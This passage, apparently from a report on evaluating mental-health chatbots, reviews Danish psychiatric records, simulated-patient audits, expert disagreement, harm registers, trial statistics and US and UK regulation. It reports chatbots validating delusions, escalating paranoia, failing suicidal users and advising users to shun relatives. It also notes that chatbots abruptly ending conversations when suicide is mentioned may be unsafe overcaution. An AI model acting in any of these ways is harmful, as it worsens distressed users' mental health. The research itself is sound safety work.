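| Those with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of bad conversations rose because far more people were using them. The trend is plausible, but the absolute numbers are probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues took their failure rates from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, which the company selected because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI states that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use. The estimate also assumes that users of every other chatbot resemble ChatGPT users.

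### The Danish patient records

Medical records have an advantage over chat logs because clinicians write down what happened to the patient. Aarhus University's *New research* (2026) describes a search of psychiatric service records in one Danish region. The search covered more than 10 million clinical notes and 53,974 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

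Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or ease loneliness.

Nobody systematically asked the patients in the Danish study about chatbots, so the rate of harm can't be calculated by dividing 38 by either the 53,974 psychiatric patients (0.07%) or the 126 whose notes mention chatbot use (30%). Diel and colleagues cite surveys in which roughly 25 to 50% of people had used chatbots for their mental health. Use was lower in the early part of the Danish study, which began before ChatGPT's release. Even if only 5% of the patients had used one, that would be about 2,700 people, far more than the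 126 identified from the notes.

A clinician is also more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems to be part of the problem. A patient who asks ChatGPT for recipes, or who calms down after talking to it at night, may never mention it. The 30% figure is therefore too high as an estimate of risk among users, and 0.07% is too low as an estimate for all patients because many harms went unrecorded. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told NR Times that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg" (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*). He also said that the number of notes rose over time partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots.

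The study leaves out people who never reached these psychiatric services, including anyone who died before seeing a psychiatrist. It has no comparison group, and its researchers stress that the notes are not evidence that chatbots caused the harm. Their criteria counted patients whose delusions were about a chatbot, but some of these patients might have been just as ill with a different delusion, since people had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed.

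The study is still better evidence than a set of news stories, because the researchers searched every record in a defined population and read favourable mentions as well as unfavourable ones. It gives clinicians good reason to ask psychiatric patients about their chatbot use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (2026) offers a standard way to ask, covering how and why patients use AI, their attachment to it, their ability to tell what is real, any risks, and the effect on daily life.

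If every clinic asked such questions, researchers could run a case-control study, which starts with people who already have a rare illness and so needs far fewer participants than a trial. Suppose they question 500 people with a first episode of psychosis and 500 similar people without one. In the month before the illness began, 100 of the patients used a chatbot for more than an hour a day, compared with 50 of the others over the same period. The odds of heavy use are then

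(100 / 400) / (50 / 450) = 2.25

times as high among the patients. This would be a strong reason to investigate further. But someone on the verge of psychosis often sleeps badly and becomes absorbed in strange ideas, either of which could lead to long nights with a chatbot. The researchers would need to find out which came first.

### Simulated patients

Researchers can test a chatbot on simulated patients before testing it on people. One language model writes the patient's messages, and another scores the chatbot's replies. A team can run thousands of conversations about suicide this way in a few days without harming anyone. Drug developers similarly test for toxicity in the laboratory before giving a drug to volunteers.

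Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, simulated 369 therapy sessions about alcohol problems. They tested six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, on 15 invented patients. Their categories of harm draw on the same psychotherapy research as Linden's scheme and the Negative Effects Questionnaire, and they distinguish three levels:

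- Acute crises, such as a patient expressing a clear intention to die. The chatbot should assess the danger, calm the situation, recommend emergency services and ask for human help.
- Warning signs, such as rising hopelessness. The simulation tracks these from 1 to 5 as the conversation goes on.
- Adverse outcomes, such as dropping out of therapy or suicide.

Some of the agents validated simulated patients' delusions or failed to calm suicidal patients. Following patients over several sessions can also reveal harm that isn't apparent in any single reply. However, a language model generates each patient's hopelessness score by predicting how such a person would react, so the score will be wrong if the prediction is wrong.

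Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, concentrated on severe mental illness. Their system, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief or help with a risky plan. They tested each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots:

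5 × 6 × 3 × 9 = 810 conversations.

Each conversation lasted up to 10 exchanges. A judge model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and rose as conversations went on. Simulated users without a mental health problem received much safer replies. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

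The researchers also tested whether one reply could change the course of a conversation. They took the first seriously concerning reply in each of 482 conversations, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's score was about 0.4 points lower than in the original conversations. This is good evidence that bad replies lead to more bad replies, but the effect is small on a 10-point scale.

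SIM-VAIL can't show how often chatbots behave badly with real users, because the model playing the user had instructions to provoke a failure and ended the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor", which is reasonable if it means that chatbots have at least these weaknesses. But the results don't give a minimum rate of harm in ordinary use, where few people are trying to make the chatbot fail.

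The ranking of chatbots also depends partly on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02, when Claude models filled both roles. Its score worsened to 1.9 when GPT-5 filled them. That is still better than the runner-up GPT-5's 3.02, but the 3.02 came from a Claude judge, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated how delusions might grow. In 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee with varying levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six attitudes, some of which encouraged paranoia. The simulation therefore shows what could happen once a chatbot has started to encourage someone, but provides little evidence of how often chatbots start.

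Simulations become more realistic when they draw on real conversations. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published tests of 77 versions of AI systems in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as role-play about suicide.

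Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, went further and based their simulated users on the chat histories of 22 people, who had each donated at least six months of conversations. They created 1,584 characters from these histories by varying the users' tone and knowledge of health. Each character had 60 sessions with an AI assistant that remembered earlier sessions. In most of the simulations, a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety interrupted the conversation halfway through.

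The assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice. More often it pushed people towards a next step before they were ready, or failed to follow up on the crisis and help them plan. A test that scored one reply at a time would miss both failures. Reviewers rated simulated messages as true to the character about as often as real ones (87.9% and 88.0%), so the imitation was convincing in everyday conversation. But the crises were scripted, and the assistant was an open model rather than a popular chatbot. The 14,256 simulations were also based on only 22 people.

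### When experts disagree about a good reply

All these tests need someone to decide what a good reply is. If psychiatrists disagree about this, a chatbot's score will depend on which psychiatrist wrote the rules.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, using the same instructions. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage.

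Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed on principle, so adding raters probably wouldn't solve the problem. One put immediate safety first, another cared most about keeping the person talking, and the third paid more attention to culture. Suppose a chatbot answers a suicidal message with a crisis line number and ends the conversation. The first psychiatrist might give this 5 out of 5 and the second 1 out of 5, for an average of 3 that reflects neither opinion.

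Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is, but larger groups don't agree much better. In the SIM-VAIL study, 27 clinicians rated chatbot replies, and agreement between them was 0.31. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the judge model agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other. The model is therefore about as good as one more clinician, but that is a low standard when clinicians agree so little.

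OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That sounds much better, but some of this agreement is luck. If clinicians approve of 70% of replies, two who judged at random would agree

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time.

Experts can still agree on extreme cases. In another check, SIM-VAIL's judge almost perfectly separated conversations chosen as clearly dangerous from those chosen as clearly safe. So a very bad score is probably a good reason not to release a chatbot, but a small difference between two decent scores means little.

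### Whether test scores predict harm

We can only find out whether a test predicts harm by comparing its scores with what happens to people. Engineers trust crash-test dummies because they have checked the readings against injuries to human bodies. Tests with simulated patients have no comparable record. Steenstra and colleagues write that no study has shown that assessments with actors playing patients can detect or predict harm to real ones. They use this as an argument against human testers, who can't come to harm because they are only pretending to be ill, but the same is true of a language model playing a patient.

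Weilnhammer and colleagues designed SIM-VAIL to compare chatbots, and they warn against reading its results as clinical predictions for individual users.

Even a comparison of chatbots can go wrong if the mix of conversations in the test differs from the mix in real life. For example, a test might consist half of obvious crises and half of role-play about suicide.

| | Fails in obvious crises | Fails in role-play | Test result | Failures in real use |
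|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 2% | 30% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Chatbot B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Chatbot B wins the test. But if 95% of real crises are obvious and 5% involve role-play, chatbot A fails in only

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

of them, and is about three times as safe. Test designers therefore need data on real use, like the information that Transluce received.

Tests may also reward the wrong behaviour. Many chatbots stop a conversation when someone mentions suicide, and a simple test will count this as safe. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* compares this to a therapist walking out of the room when the conversation gets hard. In psychotherapy, ending treatment abruptly tends to go with worse outcomes, and people who call crisis lines often improve during the call. This doesn't prove that stopping the conversation harms chatbot users, but it leaves open whether doing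 so is safe, which only a study of people can answer.

For now, simulations are most useful for deciding which chatbots are safe enough to test on people and what researchers should watch for. A chatbot that does well in simulations still needs a trial. If a chatbot encourages simulated manic patients to spend their savings, its developer should fix that before anyone recruits volunteers.

### Following whole conversations and the people in them

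*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* makes the most detailed case for changing how researchers look for severe harm. It first argues that danger builds up gradually, so researchers should judge the whole conversation and not just the last reply. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, and an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations found that models did worse over several exchanges than in one. Yet many tests last five exchanges or fewer, while harmful spirals can last hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

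Researchers should report when a chatbot first endorses a false belief, how its replies change after that, and whether it keeps offering help. They should also compare results from short tests with results from much longer ones. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI published results from 40-exchange conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 performed worse as the conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

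The second argument is that even a complete transcript doesn't reveal someone's state of mind. Two people can write nearly the same words when one is calm and the other is close to a breakdown. The psychiatric patients at greatest risk are sometimes those who say the least, while someone whose messages make no sense may be no danger to anyone. Researchers should therefore ask people after a conversation how certain they are of their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. They should also find out how people slept that night.

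These measurements would help with rare events. A trial with 300 people can't detect a rise in psychosis, but it could detect that one chatbot makes people more certain of their suspicions and sleep an hour less. The difficulty is the same as with alliance. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot that raises certainty or reduces sleep also causes more psychosis, so these changes are warning signs and can't replace counting cases of psychosis.

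To count cases, the paper proposes that clinicians report any they suspect, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes, detentions under mental health law and self-harm. The proposal, which Østergaard co-wrote, would fix several weaknesses of the Danish study.

The main objection is privacy. A transcript may contain someone's most distressing thoughts and details about relatives who never agreed to have them shared. The paper recommends removing names, storing identities separately and limiting who can read the data, but a long conversation can identify someone even without a name. Requiring consent also affects who is included in the data. People who believe that a chatbot has revealed a secret truth to them may refuse to share the conversation with a psychiatrist, and people who have died can't consent.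 Researchers could ask their families for permission, as some studies of suicide already do.

### What a register would need

In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) call for a public register where health professionals, users and families can report harm from chatbots, as they already can for drugs. Such a register could reveal a new kind of harm within weeks. To show whether chatbots are causing more harm, researchers would also need to know how many people use them, how many would have become ill anyway, and how to judge what caused each case.

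Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 30 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. Then 3,000 users will develop a first psychosis within a year even if the chatbot is harmless. The register records only a small share of these cases.

| | New cases among users | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless chatbot | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
| Chatbot that causes 300 cases | 3,300 | 5% | 165 |
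| Harmless chatbot after heavy news coverage | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |

The difference between 150 and 165 reports could easily be due to chance, so the register would probably not reveal that the chatbot had made 300 people psychotic. But it would flag the harmless chatbot in the last row, because news coverage had made doctors more likely to report.

A search of an incident database can return many more reports than distinct cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects news reports, for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

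They recommend estimating the number of people exposed separately from the number harmed, and giving no answer when the data are too poor. Companies would have to supply much of the information on exposure, ideally by age and hours of use, because a register's reports don't show how many people use a chatbot without trouble.

The register also needs good rules for judging cause. Without them, it could repeat the error in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in the monitor. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, lists the Danish study as an incident in which chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and suicides, although the Danish researchers had said that their study couldn't show this.

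Assessors could rate each report on a scale like Linden's, as drug safety staff do when they sort reports into categories such as probable, possible and unlikely. They would have to check whether the symptoms began before the heavy chatbot use and add a category for cases where the chatbot was one of several causes, such as that of the patient with substance-induced psychosis.

Existing laws require little reporting of AI incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only catastrophic events and only a few leading developers, and New York's will do the same from 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required such reports.

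Even a well-run register can't replace random assignment, but companies could randomly assign users themselves when they update a chatbot. Suppose a company gives a new version to a million randomly chosen users a month before a million others. In one week of that month, 1,500 people with the old version show signs of suicidal planning, compared with 1,300 with the new one. The difference of 200 is almost four times its standard error of about 53, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

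If users mention suicide less often with the new version, that might not mean fewer of them are suicidal. If the new version cuts people off when they mention dying, they may just stop bringing it up. To rule this out, the company would have to ask users for permission to link their accounts to hospital records, and count admissions for self-harm in both groups.

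## Weighing benefits against harms

After a trial has counted how many people got better and how many got worse, someone has to decide whether the chatbot is worth using. Doctors often start with two figures. The number needed to treat is how many people must receive an intervention for one more person to benefit than in the comparison group. The number needed to harm is how many must receive it for one more person to be harmed than in that group.

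Suppose an eight-week trial compares a chatbot with no treatment in people with depression. With the chatbot, 40% respond, meaning that their PHQ-9 scores fall by at least half, compared with 30% without it. But 7% deteriorate with the chatbot and only 5% without it. Then

number needed to treat = 1 / (0.40 − 0.30) = 10

number needed to harm = 1 / (0.07 − 0.05) = 50.

If 50 people use the chatbot, about five more of them respond and one more gets worse.

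The benefit in this example is realistic. An effect size of 0.3, roughly the average in the chatbot trials that Torous cites, would raise the response rate from 30% to about 41% if scores follow a bell curve. The harm is hypothetical. Self-guided online programmes reduced deterioration on average, and chatbot trials have been too small to show whether chatbots do the same.

Both figures apply only to this comparison group and these eight weeks, and each covers a single outcome.

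### How the verdict can change

This chatbot produces five extra responses for each extra deterioration, so it does more good than harm if a deterioration is less than five times as bad as a response is good. This is true when the changes are similar in size, such as a fall from 16 to 8 for a response and a rise from 10 to 17 for a deterioration.

A few severe cases can be enough to reverse that. Suppose one in 20 of the extra deteriorations involves a suicide attempt, which we count as 100 times as bad as a response is good. We count each of the others as 1. The average deterioration then has a weight of

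0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95,

so the chatbot does more harm than good. This takes only one extra suicide attempt per 1,000 users. A trial that gave the chatbot to 200 people would have an 82% chance of seeing no extra attempt at all.

The weights are value judgements, and people with depression are better placed to make them than the company selling the chatbot. Researchers can ask these people beforehand how much extra risk of getting worse they would accept for a given chance of getting better. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, says in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) that it considers such preferences when researchers collect them in a structured, scientific way. Researchers should still publish the raw counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

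It also matters who bears the harm. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot, and it raises everyone's chance of responding by 10 percentage points. Of these people, 100 have had a psychotic episode, and all 20 extra deteriorations occur among them.

| | Extra responses | Extra deteriorations |
|---|---|---|
| 900 people with no history of psychosis | 90 | 0 |
| 100 people with a history of psychosis | 10 | 20 |

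Keeping the chatbot from people with a history of psychosis would prevent all the extra harm and lose only a tenth of the benefit. But a company can do this only if it knows which users have that history, and it won't know if it asks them only for an email address.

A chatbot can harm people who never used it, for example by advising a user to stop speaking to their sister. Harm to people like the sister deserves extra weight, because they get nothing in return and never agreed to the risk.

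Whether the chatbot's benefits outweigh its harms depends most on what people would do without it. In these invented figures, 40% of chatbot users respond and 7% deteriorate, as before.

| Alternative | Respond | Deteriorate | Extra responses per 100 with the chatbot | Extra deteriorations per 100 with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 5% | 10 | 2 |
| Self-help material | 38% | 5% | 2 | 2 |
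| Therapist | 50% | 4% | −10 | 3 |

The first row applies to someone facing a long wait for a therapist, so the chatbot may be worth trying as long as they keep their place in the queue. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told FDA advisers that digital tools help most when people are getting no other care, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

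Almost everyone has self-help material as an alternative. Torous cites a study in which collections of popular online content did nearly as well as purpose-built digital programmes, with a difference of less than 0.15 standard deviations.

### What to settle before a trial starts

Suppose the invented trial had 200 people per group. With the chatbot, 80 people responded and 14 deteriorated, compared with 60 and 10 without it. The company could truthfully announce that its chatbot works (p ≈ 0.04) and that it found no significant increase in deterioration (p ≈ 0.4). But the standard error of the difference in deterioration is

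√(0.07 × 0.93 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 2.7 points fewer deteriorations to 6.7 points more. At the upper end, the number needed to harm is 15, and two more people get worse for every three more who respond. The trial didn't find a harm, but it also didn't show that the chatbot is safe.

To show that, researchers have to set a margin for extra harm in advance, as in a non-inferiority trial. The margin should depend on the expected benefit. If researchers expect 10 extra responses per 100 people and count a deterioration as twice as bad as a response is good, 5 extra deteriorations per 100 would cancel out the benefit. A margin of 2.5 would preserve at least half of the expected benefit. If the chatbot causes no extra deterioration and the usual rate is 5%, a trial needs about 1,200 people per group for an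 80% chance of passing this test.

Researchers also need stopping rules, which specify when to pause the trial or end it early. An independent committee usually checks the results at fixed times. It might pause the trial after any suicide attempt that the chatbot probably contributed to, and stop it if significantly more people have deteriorated with the chatbot than without it. For example, the trial would stop if 12 of the first 100 people with the chatbot had deteriorated, compared with 4 of the first 100 without it (p ≈ 0.04).

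Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, a chatbot with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to make a difference at least once. That may be acceptable when the committee is looking for harm, because a false alarm wastes only money and time. The threshold for stopping because the chatbot works should be much stricter. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, and they end before slower harms such as dependence have time to appear.

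Finally, researchers should name the few subgroups in which they will look for harm, such as people with suicidal thoughts or past psychosis. If one participant in ten belongs to a subgroup, a two-arm trial of 2,000 people has about 100 of them in each arm. That is enough to detect a rise in the deterioration rate from 5% to about 17%, but not a smaller one. Researchers therefore have to recruit extra people from the subgroups they are most worried about.

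### When the chatbot changes

Companies replace their models within months, so a trial's results may describe a chatbot that is no longer available. Torous asks researchers to say whether they are studying a model version, a whole product or something more general. Writing "We tested ChatGPT" is too vague, because the instructions, safeguards and interface around a model can determine whether the chatbot misses a sign of danger. Results that hold for several models are more likely to hold for later models.

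A developer can't run a full trial for every update. For some changes a bridging study would do, which is a smaller study that tests whether the results of an earlier trial still apply. There is no agreed rule for deciding which changes need what, but this would be a reasonable one:

| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A new disorder, younger users, a new kind of therapy or less human monitoring | New trial |
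| A new underlying model, a longer memory, a voice or a warmer personality | Bridging study |
| A new layout or a corrected crisis line number | Repeat of the tests with simulated patients |

Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the FDA committee that any new therapeutic strategy a chatbot develops needs a separate trial. Reducing staff monitoring also calls for a new trial, because the staff may have kept participants safe. Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer personality, which may seem like a cosmetic change, made people sadder when conversations ended, so a bridging study should measure attachment as well as symptoms.

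In a bridging study, researchers could randomly assign people to the old or new version of the AI for a month and test whether the new version is at most slightly worse. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 390 people per group. This would show whether the new version kept the average benefit, but it would almost certainly miss a rare harm.

Bridging studies can also let a benefit disappear gradually. Suppose a chatbot starts with an effect size of 0.3 and each new version is 0.1 worse than the last. Every version could pass a large enough bridging study with a margin of 0.2, but the benefit would be gone after three updates. Developers should therefore compare new versions with the version they originally tested.

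That may be impossible if the original version no longer exists. Many developers build on a model that another company can change or withdraw. The FDA has asked how developers should detect and evaluate such changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Large companies could test each chatbot update by randomly assigning willing new users to the old or new version and giving them questionnaires at the start and after eight weeks. Detecting a rise in the deterioration rate from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200 people per group. A company with 5,000 willing new users a month could recruit both groups in just over three months, and could then reverse the update if it had made more people worse.

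But comparing two versions can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. To test that, the company would have to make some people wait for access, and many would use a competitor's app instead. The company would also control the data. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology urged the FDA to require access for independent researchers, so that they could test each version on simulated crises.

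Other speakers at the same meeting disagreed about whether regulators can keep up with changing chatbots. Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, wanted developers to test their chatbots continually while the FDA audits their methods. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate products that change constantly, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted developers to show before approval how their chatbots' behaviour might drift. Jacobson's proposal is the most practical, but an audit is of little use unless developers have committed in advance to which tests they will run and what counts as failure.

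### What regulators ask for

The United States has no settled standard for therapy chatbots. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. Its advice doesn't bind the FDA, but it is the most detailed indication so far of what American regulators might require. The FDA asked the committee to imagine a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. Members wanted trials with:

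- tougher comparisons than a waiting list
- as few exclusions as possible
- outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as daily functioning
- a count of how often the chatbot misses signs of danger
- clinician oversight at first, with less of it in later stages.

After release, they wanted companies to watch for changes in performance, excessive use and adverse events.

The committee wanted much stronger evidence for a chatbot that people could get without a prescription. It would consider such a chatbot only for people diagnosed with mild depression, and only if the evidence was as good as that for supervised use. Members thought AI couldn't yet reliably diagnose depression by itself, because diagnosis involves ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicide risk. They were very uncomfortable with children and adolescents using such a chatbot unsupervised.

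In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

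Not every device would need a trial that follows new patients. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists other options, such as having clinicians judge real cases. These may be enough for software that drafts X-ray reports, because an expert can check whether a report is correct. They provide much weaker evidence for a therapy chatbot, because a patient may get worse even if clinicians approve of every reply.

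The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* sets no requirements, and it drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In September, the FDA still planned to issue separate guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments. MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot programme lets some companies collect data from patients without prior authorisation. One of them is Limbic, whose AI voice agent offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

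Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) requires manufacturers to provide evidence that a product is safe and effective if it has a medical purpose and works in a sufficiently complex way, according to the agency's *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification*. Chatbots that tailor emotional guidance to what a user writes are complex enough, as PharmiWeb explains, so whether their manufacturers must provide this evidence depends mostly on the chatbots' purpose.

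British policy is also still changing. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) describes a programme, announced in November, to work out how to evaluate the safety of new mental health technology.

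### Wellness and treatment claims

In both countries, the evidence a company needs depends largely on what it claims. American law doesn't treat software as a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day". The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA revised its wellness policy in January 2026, in line with the government's push for deregulation.

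The British regulator, the MHRA, considers more than the wording of the claim. Under its *Digital Mental Health Technology*, an app for "low mood" can have a medical purpose if its marketing suggests that people with diagnosable depression might use it. An app can also have a medical purpose if it includes the PHQ-9 and lets people continue whatever their score. The MHRA also suggests monitoring how people use a product.

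Ash shows how unclear the distinction between a wellness product and therapy can be. Bockting and colleagues note that it launched in August 2025 as "the first AI designed for therapy". Its pilot study recruited people with symptoms of depression or anxiety. But three months after the launch, Thomas Hull, a psychologist at its maker, Slingshot AI, presented it to the FDA committee as an example of a low-risk wellness product. He said the app repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care. Zuckerman argued at the same meeting that the distinction fails because vulnerable people can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

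The distinction also gives companies a reason to avoid trials. A company has to prove a claim that its chatbot treats depression, but it can often sell to the same people without any proof if it promises "support" instead. In *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, Torous and Cipriani describe how the maker of one of the first mental health chatbots announced in summer 2025 that it would withdraw its main product, partly because of regulation. Its users could still turn to ChatGPT, which didn't have to meet the same requirements.

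### Whether general-purpose chatbots should meet a medical standard

The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) states that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. Bockting and colleagues disagree, and want regulators to treat ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as high-risk, like medical devices, and to have them tested for harm before release. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues that any language model that provides something like therapy should count as a medical device.

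The main reason to agree with them is that a disclaimer doesn't change what people use a chatbot for. More people seek emotional support from general-purpose assistants than from chatbots built to provide it, and most reports of severe harm involve general-purpose ones. Rules that cover only purpose-built chatbots therefore miss most of the danger.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), argues that badly designed rules could delay access to useful tools, and that the FDA shouldn't extend them to software outside the legal definition of a device. A company facing medical regulation might also make its assistant refuse to discuss feelings at all, which could deprive users of a benefit. Torous cites a pilot study in which a general-purpose model reduced depression about as much as a purpose-built chatbot did, and both did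 better than questionnaires alone.

Abrams warned the FDA committee that once a chatbot has medical authorisation, its maker may use that authorisation as a defence against people the chatbot has harmed.

It would make sense to separate evidence of benefit from evidence of safety. A company that doesn't claim to treat depression shouldn't have to prove that its assistant does so. But if hundreds of millions of people use the assistant, the company should have to show that it doesn't make distressed users worse by more than a margin set by someone outside the company. The largest companies could easily afford a trial with 1,200 people per group, and could run it on chatbots already in use without delaying anyone's access. This requirement would be harder to apply to small developers, or to models that anyone can download and modify.

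### A checklist for judging a published trial

| What to check | The error it catches |
|---|---|
| What did the comparison group get? | Crediting the chatbot with recovery that would have happened anyway, or with the drawbacks of being on a waiting list |
| Did the researchers name the main outcome before they started? | Reporting whichever of twenty results came out well |
| Did they count everyone they had randomly assigned? | Mistaking the departure of unhappy users for an improvement |
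| How many people in each group got reliably worse? | Letting a good average hide the people who were harmed |
| Did they ask everyone in both groups about adverse events? | Taking "no adverse events" at face value when nobody asked |
| Is the whole confidence interval for extra harm below a margin set in advance? | Treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety |
| Did they measure contact with other people, and follow up after access ended? | Mistaking temporary relief or dependence for recovery |
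| Whom did they exclude, and did staff monitor the conversations? | Applying a supervised result to people in crisis who use the chatbot alone |
| Which version did they test, and what has changed since? | Relying on results for a chatbot that no longer exists |
| Who ran the trial and paid for it? | Overlooking choices that favoured the researchers' own product |
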